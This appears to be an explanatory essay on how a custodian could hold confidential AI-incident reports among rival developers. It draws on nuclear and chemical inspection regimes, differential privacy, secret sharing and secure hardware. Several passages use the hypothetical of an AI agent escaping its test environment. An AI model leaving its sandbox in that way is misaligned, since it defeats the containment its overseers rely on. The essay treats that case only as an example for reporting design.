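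Companies outside health care came to rely on the rule too. WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) reports that the Federal Trade Commission issued a statement in 2014 that applied it generally. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) reports that the Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the commission did the same on 14 July. The withdrawal did not make such surveys illegal, but companies lost the assurance that the agencies would not challenge them.

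McDermott Will & Emery's *DOJ Signals Heightened Scrutiny on Information Exchanges* summarises a speech in which Doha Mekki, a senior Justice Department official, explained the department's doubts. She argued that an exchange with five participants can still be harmful, especially if together they hold much of the market, and said that new algorithms had made data more than three months old more valuable to competitors. The American Action Forum, a Washington research group, thought the department's main worry was that technology could strip the anonymity from pooled data. Mekki was concerned with competition, but her points about small groups and old data also apply to secrecy.

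Delay is also a problem for safety reports, because other companies may be exposed to the same hazard while they wait. The IAEA's late reports unintentionally give states some of the same protection, because outsiders cannot tell from the totals which year an incident happened in.

### How much detail about an AI agent?

Reports about AI agents are especially hard to make anonymous because investigators need so much detail. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that companies record what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, which tools it used, how much freedom it had by design and in practice, and who or what had given it the task. They distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the smaller part it discloses. An attacker might target a company that has to report incidents just to force its secrets into a report.

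One recommendation is that standard reports avoid free text and use categories broad enough that each contains enough reports. Categories that are too broad hide important differences between incidents, while overly narrow ones produce rare combinations that either identify the company or disappear when the custodian removes small numbers.

Suppose a form offers four levels of autonomy, six kinds of tool and five kinds of attack, which makes 120 combinations. A total of 236 reports would average about two per combination. With nine reports, at least 111 combinations would be empty, and most of the reports would probably be the only one with their combination.

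*Beyond Predictable Paths* collects expert opinion and does not test a publication scheme, so it gives no figure for how many reports are enough. It suggests varying the detail with the purpose, so that the public sees less than a court or an engineer trying to reproduce the incident. In the escaped agent example, the public could learn that "an agent left its test environment", while the competitor would still need to know which software had the flaw.

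### Adding noise to the total

Differential privacy, which adds calibrated random noise to published figures, offers a more precise defence. It ensures that adding or removing one contribution changes the probability of any result the custodian might publish by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is about 2.7, so a competitor who thought there was a 50% chance that a particular incident was in the total could become at most 73% sure after reading it.

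A common method draws the noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric around zero and usually gives small values. Its standard deviation is:

$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,c}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $c$ is the most that one contribution can change the total. To hide one incident at $\varepsilon = 1$, the added noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4, which is negligible in a total of 236.

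Noise large enough to hide one incident does not hide a state that reported ten. Removing all ten would change the total by about seven standard deviations of the noise, which a reader who knew the other states' figures would easily notice. To hide everything a contributor sent, the custodian has to limit how many incidents each contributor can add and set $c$ to that limit. With a limit of ten, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

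| Total | Noise hiding one incident | Noise hiding a contributor of up to ten incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 236 (IAEA database, 2025) | 1.4, or 0.6% | 14, or 6% |
| 9 (four AI developers) | 1.4, or 16% | 14, or 157% |

With the larger noise, the IAEA's figure for 2025 would fall between 206 and 266 in 95% of cases. The figure for the four developers would be useless, and about one time in five it would come out below zero.

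The 6% doesn't include all the error in the IAEA's total. The total would be too low as well as noisy, because a state that filed 40 reports would count as only ten. If one state sent most of the late reports in 2025, the limit would remove much of that year's increase.

Noise works whatever the reader already knows. A developer that subtracts its own five reports gets four plus the unknown noise, and it can't remove that noise by planting false reports or reading the news. But each new publication weakens the protection. If a custodian published the same total 100 times with fresh noise, the average would have a standard deviation of only 1.4. After two yearly totals at $\varepsilon = 1$ each, the competitor in the earlier example could be up to 88% sure, instead of 73%, that a particular company had contributed. Somebody must also know the true total to add noise to it, unless the contributors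 use cryptography to compute the noisy total together.

### Why four developers are harder to hide than 145 states

The noise needed to hide a contributor is the same whether there are four contributors or 145, because it depends only on the limit $c$. A larger group has a larger total, so the same noise distorts it less. If $n$ contributors each report at most $c$ incidents, the total cannot exceed $nc$. The noise as a share of the total is therefore at least:

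$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,c/\varepsilon}{nc} = \frac{\sqrt{2}}{n\varepsilon}$$

At $\varepsilon = 1$ this is 1% for 145 contributors and 35% for four. The IAEA's figure is between these, at least about 4%, because only 34 states reported anything in 2025.

The limit $c$ cancels out, so four developers cannot solve the problem by pooling ten years of reports. A longer period gives a larger total, but it also gives each developer more incidents to hide. The developers could accept weaker protection to reduce the noise. At $\varepsilon = 5$, the noise could fall to 7% of the total, but a competitor who was 50% sure of a guess could become more than 99% sure.

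Four developers also know far more about each other than most states know about their neighbours' lost radiation sources, because engineers move between the companies and journalists follow each of them closely. A competitor may therefore need only one more clue to identify an incident.

The remaining way to make the totals safer is to add contributors. Bringing the noise down to 6% would take at least 24, so the custodian would need reports from companies that use AI models as well as those that train them. Without the additional reports, the custodian could still warn developers about a particular flaw, since a warning does not have to include a count.

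## Who works there: independence, nationality and vetoes over inspectors

Random noise can protect the totals that a custodian publishes, but the custodian's staff still read the reports behind them. Some of these staff come from the discloser's rivals and will one day go back to work there. International organisations try to keep their staff independent with rules on outside instructions, secrecy and recruitment. States that admit inspectors usually also want the right to refuse particular people.

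### What staff promise

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government. It also commits member states not to try to influence the staff. Article VII of the IAEA's Statute contains both rules, along with a duty of secrecy. The chemical weapons treaty uses nearly the same words for OPCW staff and makes them responsible only to the organisation's governing bodies.

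Both the Charter and the IAEA's Statute make competence the first criterion in recruitment, followed by hiring from as many countries as possible. Under the Statute, the agency should also take account of how much each member contributes. A government that pays more therefore has some claim to more posts, and a state that distrusts the largest contributors will probably find many of their citizens on the staff.

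Mixing nationalities protects the accuracy of the findings better than the secrecy of what inspectors see. If inspectors from four countries count the same containers, one who wants to falsify the result has to persuade or deceive the other three. But any of the four can describe the plant to an old colleague at home, and each extra nationality adds a government that might ask for such information. These conversations leave little trace, so the organisation may never learn that it should dismiss someone.

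### The right to refuse a name

Designation is a state's acceptance of a named inspector for work on its territory. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, sets out the procedure:

1. The Director General sends the state the person's name, qualifications, nationality and grade.
2. The state has 30 days to say whether it accepts.
3. If it refuses, the agency must propose someone else.
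4. The state can also object later, at any time after it has accepted.
5. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board of Governors "with a view to appropriate action".

The agreement does not say what that action might be, or how many refusals count as repeated.

The Additional Protocol changes the default, so a state that does not respond within three months has accepted the inspector. It also requires the state to issue any visa within a month, valid for at least a year. INFCIRC/153 asks only for visas "as quickly as possible", so a state can accept an inspector on paper and then delay the visa.

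The chemical weapons treaty is stricter about timing.

| Rules | If the state does not reply | If it objects later | If refusals hamper the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | The inspector has no designation | No waiting period | The Board considers the refusals |
| Additional Protocol | Acceptance after three months | As in INFCIRC/153 | As in INFCIRC/153 |
| Chemical weapons treaty | Acceptance after 30 days | The objection takes effect after 30 days | The Executive Council considers them |

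Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state that has received notice of an inspection can no longer remove anyone from the team. INFCIRC/153 has no such rule, although it requires the agency to include the inspectors' names in its notice. A state that saw a centrifuge specialist on the list could in principle withdraw its acceptance before the team arrived. Unannounced visits avoid this problem, but only inspectors the state has already accepted can make them.

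### Iran's refusals

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran in December 2006. On 17 January 2007 Iran refused ten inspectors whom the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had proposed as replacements for departing staff, and objected to 38 others it had previously accepted, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007). The agency asked Iran to reconsider, saying the decision would reduce its flexibility and make its use of resources less efficient. A month later it had received no answer. Security Council Report's *February 2007 Monthly Forecast* (2007) also mentions reports that Iran had expelled the leader of the agency's mission.

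Iranian officials gave different accounts of why Iran barred 38 IAEA inspectors. Boroujerdi, an Iranian member of parliament, said that nationality was "not the main basis" for the decision, according to Oneindia (2007). But Arms Control Wonk's *Two Can Play at This Game* (2007), a post on a specialist blog, described all 38 as French, British, German or Canadian. If so, nationality must have mattered a good deal. An unnamed Iranian diplomat said that Iran barred inspectors who neglected their legal duties and took "unprofessional measures", according to Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007). He added that the agency had proposed more than 200 inspectors, so the 38 were fewer than one in five.

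The agency itself weakened any case for action by its Board. That January, its spokeswoman said that enough inspectors remained for it to do its work (Fleming 2007, *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran*). She also said that the details of designation were confidential between the agency and the country concerned. Confidentiality protects a state that has an awkward reason for refusing an inspector, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the reason is a good one.

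Iran made a more specific accusation in 2010, when it rejected two inspectors over what it called "false and wrong statements" in the agency's May report. According to *IAEA, Iran Clash on Inspections Report* (Crail, 2010), the agency had reported that inspectors heard in January about research on pyroprocessing, a method Iran was supposedly using to make uranium metal, and that the equipment was gone when they returned in April. Iran denied doing the research or moving anything.

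The IAEA replied in *Inspectors in Iran* (2010) that the report was "fully accurate" and that it had full confidence in the two inspectors' professionalism and impartiality. Outsiders could not check the disputed conversation, so they had to decide whom to believe. The American ambassador said Iran was banning the inspectors "because they report accurately". The Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of 118 developing countries that included Iran, replied that a state does not have to justify refusing an inspector. In its 2021 letter, Iran also accused former agency officials of leaking.

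The bloc had the better legal argument. A former safeguards official told Crail that an arbitration tribunal would probably not find that Iran had broken its agreement, and that the Director General could do little except describe the obstruction in his reports. Some Western members of the Board still thought there was a case, because Iran had banned more than 40 inspectors in four years, according to the Associated Press (2010). Their case depended on showing that the refusals impeded inspections. Iran's ambassador said that 150 inspectors still had Iran's approval and that only about ten were usually in the country.

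The number of approved inspectors is a poor measure of the agency's capacity to inspect, because inspectors are not interchangeable. Suppose 150 approved inspectors include 12 centrifuge specialists who can each work 100 days a year in Iran, and the enrichment plants need 1,000 specialist days a year. The 12 can supply 1,200 days. If Iran refuses four of them, the list shrinks by less than 3%, but the other eight can supply only 800 days, a fifth less than the plants need. The agency can train more specialists, but Iran can refuse them too.

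On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several IAEA inspectors, shortly after removing another. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Grossi (2023) said that Iran had removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors there. He said they had "unique knowledge in enrichment technology" and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He condemned the decision as disproportionate and unprecedented but conceded that the safeguards agreement "formally permitted" it. Two months later he called it a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023).

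This time Iran's foreign ministry said it was retaliating for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, rather than citing the inspectors' conduct, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). A diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed every French and German member of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons, according to Dawn (2023). Inspectors are not allowed to take instructions from their governments, but Iran excluded them because of those governments' policies.

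The veto can also affect inspectors who are not barred. A state knows who visited each plant, so it can usually work out who noticed a problem, and the agency cannot hide that inspector's identity the way NASA hides a pilot's. An inspector who has spent ten years learning one country's plants risks their career by correctly reporting a problem there. There is no evidence that any inspector kept quiet about Iran for this reason, but it would be very hard to detect if one had.

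Since June 2025 the dispute has moved from individuals to the agency as a whole. On 15 November 2026 Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, ruled out access to the bombed plants until the war ended for good and Iran's other conditions were met. He said the inspection request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran also cited an American offer of rewards for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

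Proposing different inspectors would not answer either objection, because neither has much to do with nationality. Anyone who goes in to weigh the uranium will see whether the hall around it survived. The agency already gives the attackers some information about the damage from what it observes at a distance. In October, Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the plants since June 2025.

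### When inspectors did help an intelligence service

Iran's suspicions have a precedent in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM needed weapons specialists quickly. Most worked for governments, so it borrowed them, and their governments usually kept paying their salaries. The United States also lent a U-2 spy plane and its crew, and several governments supplied intelligence.

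With this borrowed help, UNSCOM supervised the destruction of tens of thousands of chemical munitions, and in 1995, after a senior defection, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons. But Iraq kept hiding documents and equipment, and from 1996 UNSCOM listened to the radio traffic of Iraqi security units to find out how. The commission's leaders approved this, but they relied on governments for the receivers and much of the analysis. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who ran much of the work, resigned in 1998 and later complained that the United States had taken control of the eavesdropping and shared little of what it heard.

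In January 1999 unnamed American officials acknowledged to reporters that American spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's inspection teams. That March the Washington Post, citing government employees and classified documents, reported a second operation that UNSCOM's leaders had not known about. American technicians had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the relay stations of the commission's remote camera system, where it picked up Iraqi military communications.

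It is well established that American intelligence collected information through UNSCOM beyond what the commission needed. The dispute is over how much UNSCOM's leaders knew and what the United States did with the information. Richard Butler, who led the commission from 1997, denied knowingly letting anyone use it for purposes other than disarmament. In December 1998, hours after the inspectors left Iraq, the United States and Britain began a four-day bombing campaign there. Their targets included the security organisations that guarded Saddam Hussein, which UNSCOM had studied because they also helped to hide weapons. This overlap suggests that the United States may have used UNSCOM's information to choose targets, but it also had other sources. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, said in 2002 that the United States had pressed the inspectors for information about Saddam's movements.

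Iraq had called the American inspectors spies and expelled them in November 1997. The accusation turned out to be partly true, although many governments had taken it as an excuse for concealment, and Iraq was concealing things. UNSCOM never went back after the bombing, and for almost four years the only UN weapons inspections in Iraq were the IAEA's annual checks on its stored uranium.

### What UNMOVIC changed

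In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were UN employees under Article 100, and the Council asked for recruits from as many countries as possible. A fixed 0.8% of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the work through a UN-controlled account, so neither Iraq nor a donor could cut off the money.

Hans Blix, a Swede who had previously led the IAEA, ran UNMOVIC. He accepted tips from intelligence services but refused to give them information in return. This rule addressed what went wrong at UNSCOM, but it gave the services less reason to hand over their best leads. UNMOVIC also had to train new people, many of whom had never seen an Iraqi weapons plant.

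The commission still relied partly on governments. In February 2003 American U-2s and French Mirages began flying over Iraq on its behalf. Blix could decide what his own staff told Washington, but the United States presumably also used the images its planes took. In 2004 he said he suspected that the Americans had bugged his office and home in New York, which employment contracts could not have prevented.

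Iraq could not veto any of the inspectors sent under Resolution 1441, which left the choice of personnel to UNMOVIC and the IAEA. A state that cannot refuse inspectors has to rely more on the rules that govern them. Iraq accepted this arrangement only under threat of war. A custodian that depends on voluntary disclosure would probably have to give disclosers some say over who reads their reports.

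### Removing the person at the top

A government that cannot influence inspectors one by one may try to replace their boss. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first Director-General of the OPCW in 1997. In May 2000, a year before his first term ended, its members unanimously reappointed him for a second term, due to end in May 2005. *Judgment No. 2232* of the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international organisations, describes what happened next.

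In February 2002 the American representative asked Bustani to resign. On 21 March the United States, a major contributor to the organisation's budget, put a no-confidence motion to the Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, five opposed it and 18 abstained. The motion needed two-thirds of the council's 41 members, so it fell 11 votes short. The United States then called a special session of all the members. On 22 April they dismissed Bustani with immediate effect by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions, so fewer than half of the governments taking part voted to remove him.

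The Americans accused Bustani of managing finances poorly, lacking transparency and destroying staff morale. Bustani alleged that they had threatened to withhold their contributions if he stayed. He has since said that they really wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the treaty, and routine chemical inspections there would have weakened the case for war. The tribunal did not decide between these accounts, but it found that the members "felt bound" to act at the insistent request of the United States, and it called their stated reasons extremely vague.

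The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear the case, because a vote by all its members was a political decision and the Director-General was not an ordinary member of staff. The judges rejected both points in July 2003. In their view, ending an official's contract early is an administrative act even when the motive is political. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from pressure only if the members cannot end it whenever they like. Grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body.

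The OPCW's best argument was that its head should be accountable to its members. If they lose confidence in him, the organisation may stop working, and they should not have to wait three years for his contract to run out. The ruling makes it hard to remove somebody who is honest but bad at the job. For a custodian, that is probably better than making removal easy, because a poor manager does less harm to the parties that disclose information than one who knows that a large contributor can have him sacked.

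The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost pay up to May 2005, 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 euros in costs. He had not asked for his job back, and by then the OPCW had a new Director-General. The United States had secured the removal it wanted 15 months earlier, and the OPCW, which is funded by all its members, had to pay the award.

### Who pays the experts

The threat that Bustani alleged could be made just as easily today, since unpaid American dues have already left the OPCW short of money. UNMOVIC's share of oil revenue was a good defence against such pressure, but most custodians cannot copy it because it depended on the Security Council's control of another country's exports. They can instead build up a reserve or cap each member's share of the budget. With a 10% cap, no single contributor could stop the work, but the custodian would need at least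 ten willing contributors.

Staff on loan create a less visible form of dependence. The IAEA still takes what it calls cost-free experts, specialists whom a member government pays while they work for the agency. They bring skills that the agency might not be able to afford, and they sign the same undertakings as everyone else. But they usually expect to return to an employer at home, who can recall them. If one government lends six of a custodian's 20 analysts and then recalls them, the custodian loses 30% of its analysts and perhaps all its expertise in one technology.

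A custodian can reduce the risk by keeping experts lent by governments away from the files of their own government's rivals, or by having them work only on methods and equipment, not individual cases. This is easier when many specialists are available. In a field where nearly all of them work for the disclosers, such as frontier AI, the custodian may have to choose between reviewers with a conflict of interest and reviewers who cannot understand the report.

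## Replacing the trusted person with cryptography or secure hardware

If nearly everyone who could judge an AI incident report works for one of the disclosers, rivals may prefer that no person reads the reports. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Chipmakers sell processors with a protected area designed to keep even the machine's owner from reading its contents. More recently, researchers have proposed using an AI model as the custodian, which would release only the kind of answer the parties agreed on beforehand.

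### Adding up three secret numbers

Suppose three frontier developers had 3, 5 and 1 AI incidents in a year. They want to know the total, but none will reveal its own count, even to a custodian. They pick three independent organisations to run one server each, and agree to do all arithmetic modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits.

Developer A chooses two numbers at random between 0 and 99, say 41 and 77. It then works out the third number that makes all three add up to its count of 3:

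$$3 - 41 - 77 = -115 \equiv 85 \pmod{100}$$

It sends one of these numbers, known as shares, to each server. The other two developers do the same with their own counts.

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Secret count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 41 | 77 | 85 | 3 |
| Developer B | 12 | 60 | 33 | 5 |
| Developer C | 90 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Column sum, modulo 100 | 43 | 45 | 21 | 9 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes the result. Anyone can add 43, 45 and 21 to get 109, which is 9 modulo 100.

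Server 1 received a 12 from developer B, but B was equally likely to send a 12 whatever its count was. If servers 1 and 2 pool their shares, they get 72, but the third share could be any number from 0 to 99, so B's count could be too. All three servers together can recover every developer's count. B's shares of 12, 60 and 33, for example, add up to 105, which becomes 5 when the hundreds are dropped. The developers therefore need at least one server operator who refuses to conspire. Cryptography also cannot stop A and C from subtracting their own counts from the total to find B's.

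The scheme also assumes that the servers add correctly. If server 2 publishes 55 instead of 45, the total becomes 19 and nobody can tell. *Interpolation of Satellite Orbital States in the Context of ShareSat* (Varkel, 2026) distinguishes passive attackers, who follow the procedure but try to learn more than they should, from active ones, who break it. Protecting against active attackers requires extra checks, which take time.

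Adding secret numbers is quick because each server can work alone. To multiply two of them, the servers have to exchange messages, so they spend much of a complicated calculation waiting for the network.

### Cyber losses and satellites

Varkel describes a Danish sugar beet auction in 2008 as the first real-world use of the method. Estonian government agencies have since used it to study linked education and tax records. Two other projects are closer to the problem of AI incidents because competitors held the secrets.

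de Castro, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *SCRAM*, presented a platform that they had built at MIT to measure companies' losses from cyberattacks. The team told Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* that firms had previously had to share such data through a trusted third party, which intruders could break into. With SCRAM, each company encrypts its data before sending it. The platform does its sums on the encrypted figures, and every company must then use its own secret key to help unlock the answer.

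According to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*, seven large companies with average revenues of $24 billion took part. The companies entered 50 incidents and compared them with a list of nearly 200 security measures to see which failures had been most expensive. Three kinds of failure each accounted for more than $1 million in losses: failing to stop malware, letting traffic through unauthorised network ports, and keeping poor logs. All seven companies had reported blocking unauthorised ports. The researchers concluded that well-understood defences can still fail, though some companies may have overstated theirs, and the researchers could not tell which from the encrypted figures.

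*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) notes several limitations of SCRAM. It could only count and add, staff typed in the data by hand on computers disconnected from any network, and it still relied on a central body to combine the data and keys. One company had entered its data in the wrong format. An analyst with an ordinary spreadsheet would probably have spotted the bad row, but SCRAM was designed to keep anyone from seeing the data. The researchers thought they would need 70 or 80 companies to estimate the cost of particular defences failing. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking*, by Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, reports that some of the same team later used the method with 83 municipalities.

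Satellite operators need each other's data more urgently. In February 2009, an American communications satellite, Iridium 33, hit a defunct Russian one, Cosmos 2251, and the collision left more than 2,000 trackable pieces of debris. Scientific American's *Cryptographers Could Prevent Satellite Collisions* explains that data from ground telescopes had indicated the two would miss each other, while data from instruments aboard either satellite would have shown the danger. Operators keep such data private because it can reveal what a satellite can do.

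Satellite operators first relied on a custodian, the Space Data Center, which collects members' orbital data and warns them of close approaches. It had been running for ten years when the Space Data Association published *10 Years of Change in SSA* (2020). Meanwhile, cryptographers tried to make the custodian unnecessary. Kamm and Willemson (2013), in *Secure Floating-Point Arithmetic and Private Satellite Collision Analysis*, calculated the probability of a collision without revealing either orbit. Hemenway, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *High-precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities*, did this calculation between two operators with no outside servers, in a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

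Secure checks were still slow. Scientific American put a secure check at 90 seconds and an ordinary one at milliseconds. If two operators with 1,000 satellites each checked every pairing between their fleets, the million secure checks would take 1,042 days when run one after another, compared with about 17 minutes for ordinary checks at a millisecond each. The operators would first have to rule out most pairs using public tracking data.

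The latest version of this work is ShareSat, which the Estonian company Cybernetica is developing with the European Space Agency. Three servers that must not collude hold shares of each operator's data, and the operators receive only the names of the two satellites, the probability of a collision and the time of closest approach. The early version estimated positions between measurements with straight lines, which gave an average error of 15 km in Varkel's tests on real orbits. A curve through six measurements reduced the error to 3 cm, within the one-metre target. In October 2025 Cybernetica (2025) described ShareSat as validated in the laboratory and was looking for a collision-warning service to adopt it.

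More than a decade after the first demonstration, the method had not reached routine use. The operators' existing custodian may have been good enough for most of them. Dan Bogdanov, Cybernetica's chief scientific officer, also listed building international trust among the project's challenges, alongside the technical work.

Brandon, Stillman and colleagues, in *The Final Security Frontier*, think that earlier projects hid the wrong data. Anyone with a good ground station can locate a satellite, but the uncertainty in the satellite's own measurements is much harder to find out and reveals how good its sensors are. The team hid only the uncertainty figures and ran a collision-avoidance calculation between two satellites in 7.38 seconds on radiation-tolerant hardware. A separate calculation for three satellites took 0.28 seconds with protection against passive attackers and 2.7 seconds with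 protection against active ones. Hiding only the most sensitive information would also help with an escaped AI agent, where the name of the flawed software is much less sensitive than the details of the test.

### Finding a flaw that two companies share

The developer in that example wants to know whether its competitor runs the flawed software before sending a warning. The competitor will not hand over a list of its software, because the list would show an attacker where to start. Private set intersection, a form of secure computation, lets two parties compare lists and learn only which entries they have in common.

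They might try to do this by turning each entry into a fingerprint with a public formula and comparing the fingerprints. But anyone can run every published software name and flaw number through the same formula and look up the matches. The parties need a fingerprint that depends on secrets held by both of them. In one standard method, each entry becomes a number $h$, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime $p$. The developer raises its numbers to a secret power $a$, and the competitor raises its own to a secret power $b$. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The order makes no difference:

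$$(h^a)^b \equiv (h^b)^a \pmod{p}$$

For example, with small numbers, let $h = 3$, $p = 23$, $a = 3$ and $b = 5$. The developer sends 4, because $3^3 = 27$, which is 4 modulo 23. The competitor turns it into $4^5 = 1024$, which is 12 modulo 23. The competitor sends 13, because $3^5 = 243$, which is 13 modulo 23, and the developer turns it into $13^3 = 2197$, which is also 12 modulo 23. Both sides now know that they share this entry. An entry that only one of them has produces a number with no match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers.

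The developer could list only the flawed component, while the competitor listed its whole software inventory. If nothing matched, the developer could stay silent without having revealed anything about the component to the competitor. If there were a match, the competitor would learn which component worries the developer, which is a large part of what a warning has to contain.

The competitor could abuse the method by padding its list with every component in common use, to be sure of finding the developer's entry. The parties can limit the lists' length, but a limit high enough for an honest inventory leaves room for some padding. The method also needs exact matches, so if two companies discover the same new flaw but describe it in different words, their lists will not match.

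Another kind of secure computation reveals only how many entries match. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two companies that want to know how far their customers' age groups overlap. Each company writes a row of ones and zeros, so a company that targets the first two of five age groups writes 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. One company scrambles the calculation into a garbled circuit, and the other runs it without being able to read the first company's row. Two developers could compare lists of flaws in the same way, with one column per flaw. The amount of computation rises with the number of columns, and both parties still have to agree in advance what each column means.

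### A sealed room inside a processor

The protected area that chipmakers build into some processors is called a trusted execution environment. A custodian could use one to handle reports without seeing them. The parties would rely on attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware of which program it is running:

1. The developers agree on a program, and each calculates a fingerprint of its code.
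2. The custodian loads the program into the protected area of its server.
3. The processor takes its own fingerprint of what the custodian loaded and signs it with a secret key that only a genuine chip should hold.
4. Each developer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with its own.
5. The developers encrypt their reports so that only the program in the protected area can open them.
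6. The program releases the agreed answer and nothing else.

Secure hardware needs only one machine and runs far faster than secure multiparty computation, so it can handle complicated programs, including AI models. According to Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, chip makers promise protection even from an attacker who has full control over the machine's software. But the parties must read and agree on all the code, which is awkward if one of them owns part of it. Shumailov and colleagues also found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, widely used for AI, did not keep data in the chips' memory confidential, so an operator had to isolate the machines and switch them off and on again between users.

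### Three attacks in the autumn of 2025

Server processors encrypt the data they exchange with separate memory chips, but to save time they always turn the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. An attacker who taps the connection cannot read the data directly but can see when a value repeats. The attacker can eventually work out the signing key by watching the processor create signatures and comparing the repeats with known values.

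Researchers published three attacks that exploit this weakness within about a month. Each needs a small circuit board, called an interposer, placed between the processor and its memory, so the attacker must have physical access to the machine.

| Attack | Equipment cost | How it works | What it broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Redirects memory traffic after the machine has started | Protected areas of Intel and AMD server chips with older DDR4 memory |
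| WireTap | Under $1,000 | Listens to DDR4 memory traffic | The key behind attestation on Intel's SGX system |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Listens to newer DDR5 memory traffic | Intel's and AMD's latest protections, and through them Nvidia's |

Earlier estimates had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The TEE.fail team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix, used second-hand parts, according to CyberInsider. They extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines in trusted status, The Hacker News (2025) reported. With such a key, a dishonest custodian could run the developers' program on an unprotected computer and sign a statement that it was running in a protected area. Every check listed above would succeed, and the custodian could read everything.

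SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Both companies consider physical attacks of this kind outside what their products are designed to resist. That is reasonable for most customers of a large cloud company, since a thief would have to get into a guarded data centre and open the right server. But rivals who use a custodian are still exposed, because the custodian has the server in its own building, and the government of that country could get to it with a warrant. If the rivals trust the custodian not to open the machine, they could probably also trust it to keep a file secret.

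Some attacks on secure hardware do not require physical access. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on AMD's system that used only software. Makers can usually repair such a flaw, but the custodian has to install the update. The ICRC failed to install a security update in time to prevent its break-in.

Hacken, a security company, advises against relying on a single protected area for important keys and suggests dividing them among several parties. A custodian could combine the two methods by storing one share of a key on each of three protected machines in different countries, so that an attacker would have to break into all three. The parties could also put the server in a room with seals and cameras that both sides control, much as the IAEA seals nuclear equipment, but they would then depend on the people who watch the cameras.

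### Trusting one country's chips

Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so a developer that checks an attestation relies on an American company to confirm that the chip is genuine. The developer cannot independently tell whether the company kept a copy of the key or built in a weakness. An American developer may not worry about this, but a Chinese developer would have to trust that the US government has never secretly ordered the chipmaker to do either.

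The CIA's secret ownership of Crypto AG makes deliberately weakened security hardware more than a theoretical concern, although it does not show that anyone has weakened Intel's or AMD's chips. A state deciding whether to send secrets to a rival's ally still has to consider the possibility, and a laboratory can examine a chip for years without ruling out a hidden weakness.

Chinese companies such as Hygon also make processors with protected areas. Using them would only reverse the problem, since the American developer would then have to ask a foreign company for confirmation. A neutral country's chips might satisfy both sides, but no neutral country makes a widely used server processor of its own.

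Secure multiparty computation suits rivals better. Scientific American points out that the procedure is public, so each participant can write its own software, and each can also use its own hardware. In the example with three developers, an American body could run server 1 on Intel chips, a Chinese body could run server 2 on Chinese chips, and a Swiss body could choose either for server 3. If the Intel chip had a hidden weakness, whoever exploited it would get only 41, 12 and 90, which reveal nothing without the numbers on the other two servers. Chinese and American operators are also less likely to conspire with each other than two operators from one country. The method is slower, however, and works only for calculations that are simple enough.

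### An AI model that reads everything and keeps nothing

Many of a custodian's tasks are hard to write as a calculation, such as judging whether two differently worded reports describe the same flaw. Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose having a capable AI model make such judgements in a sealed setting they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment. The parties agree on the model, the exact prompt, what each side may put in, and what may come out.

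In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely, but the company will not show its code to the regulator's staff. The two sides agree on a prompt, the model examines the code and the database, and the system permits only the outputs "YES" and "NO". In another example, research groups submit lists of their projects to learn whether any of them are competing. For the escaped agent, the developer could submit its full account and the competitor its network configuration. The permitted outputs might be "not affected", "update this component" and "cannot tell".

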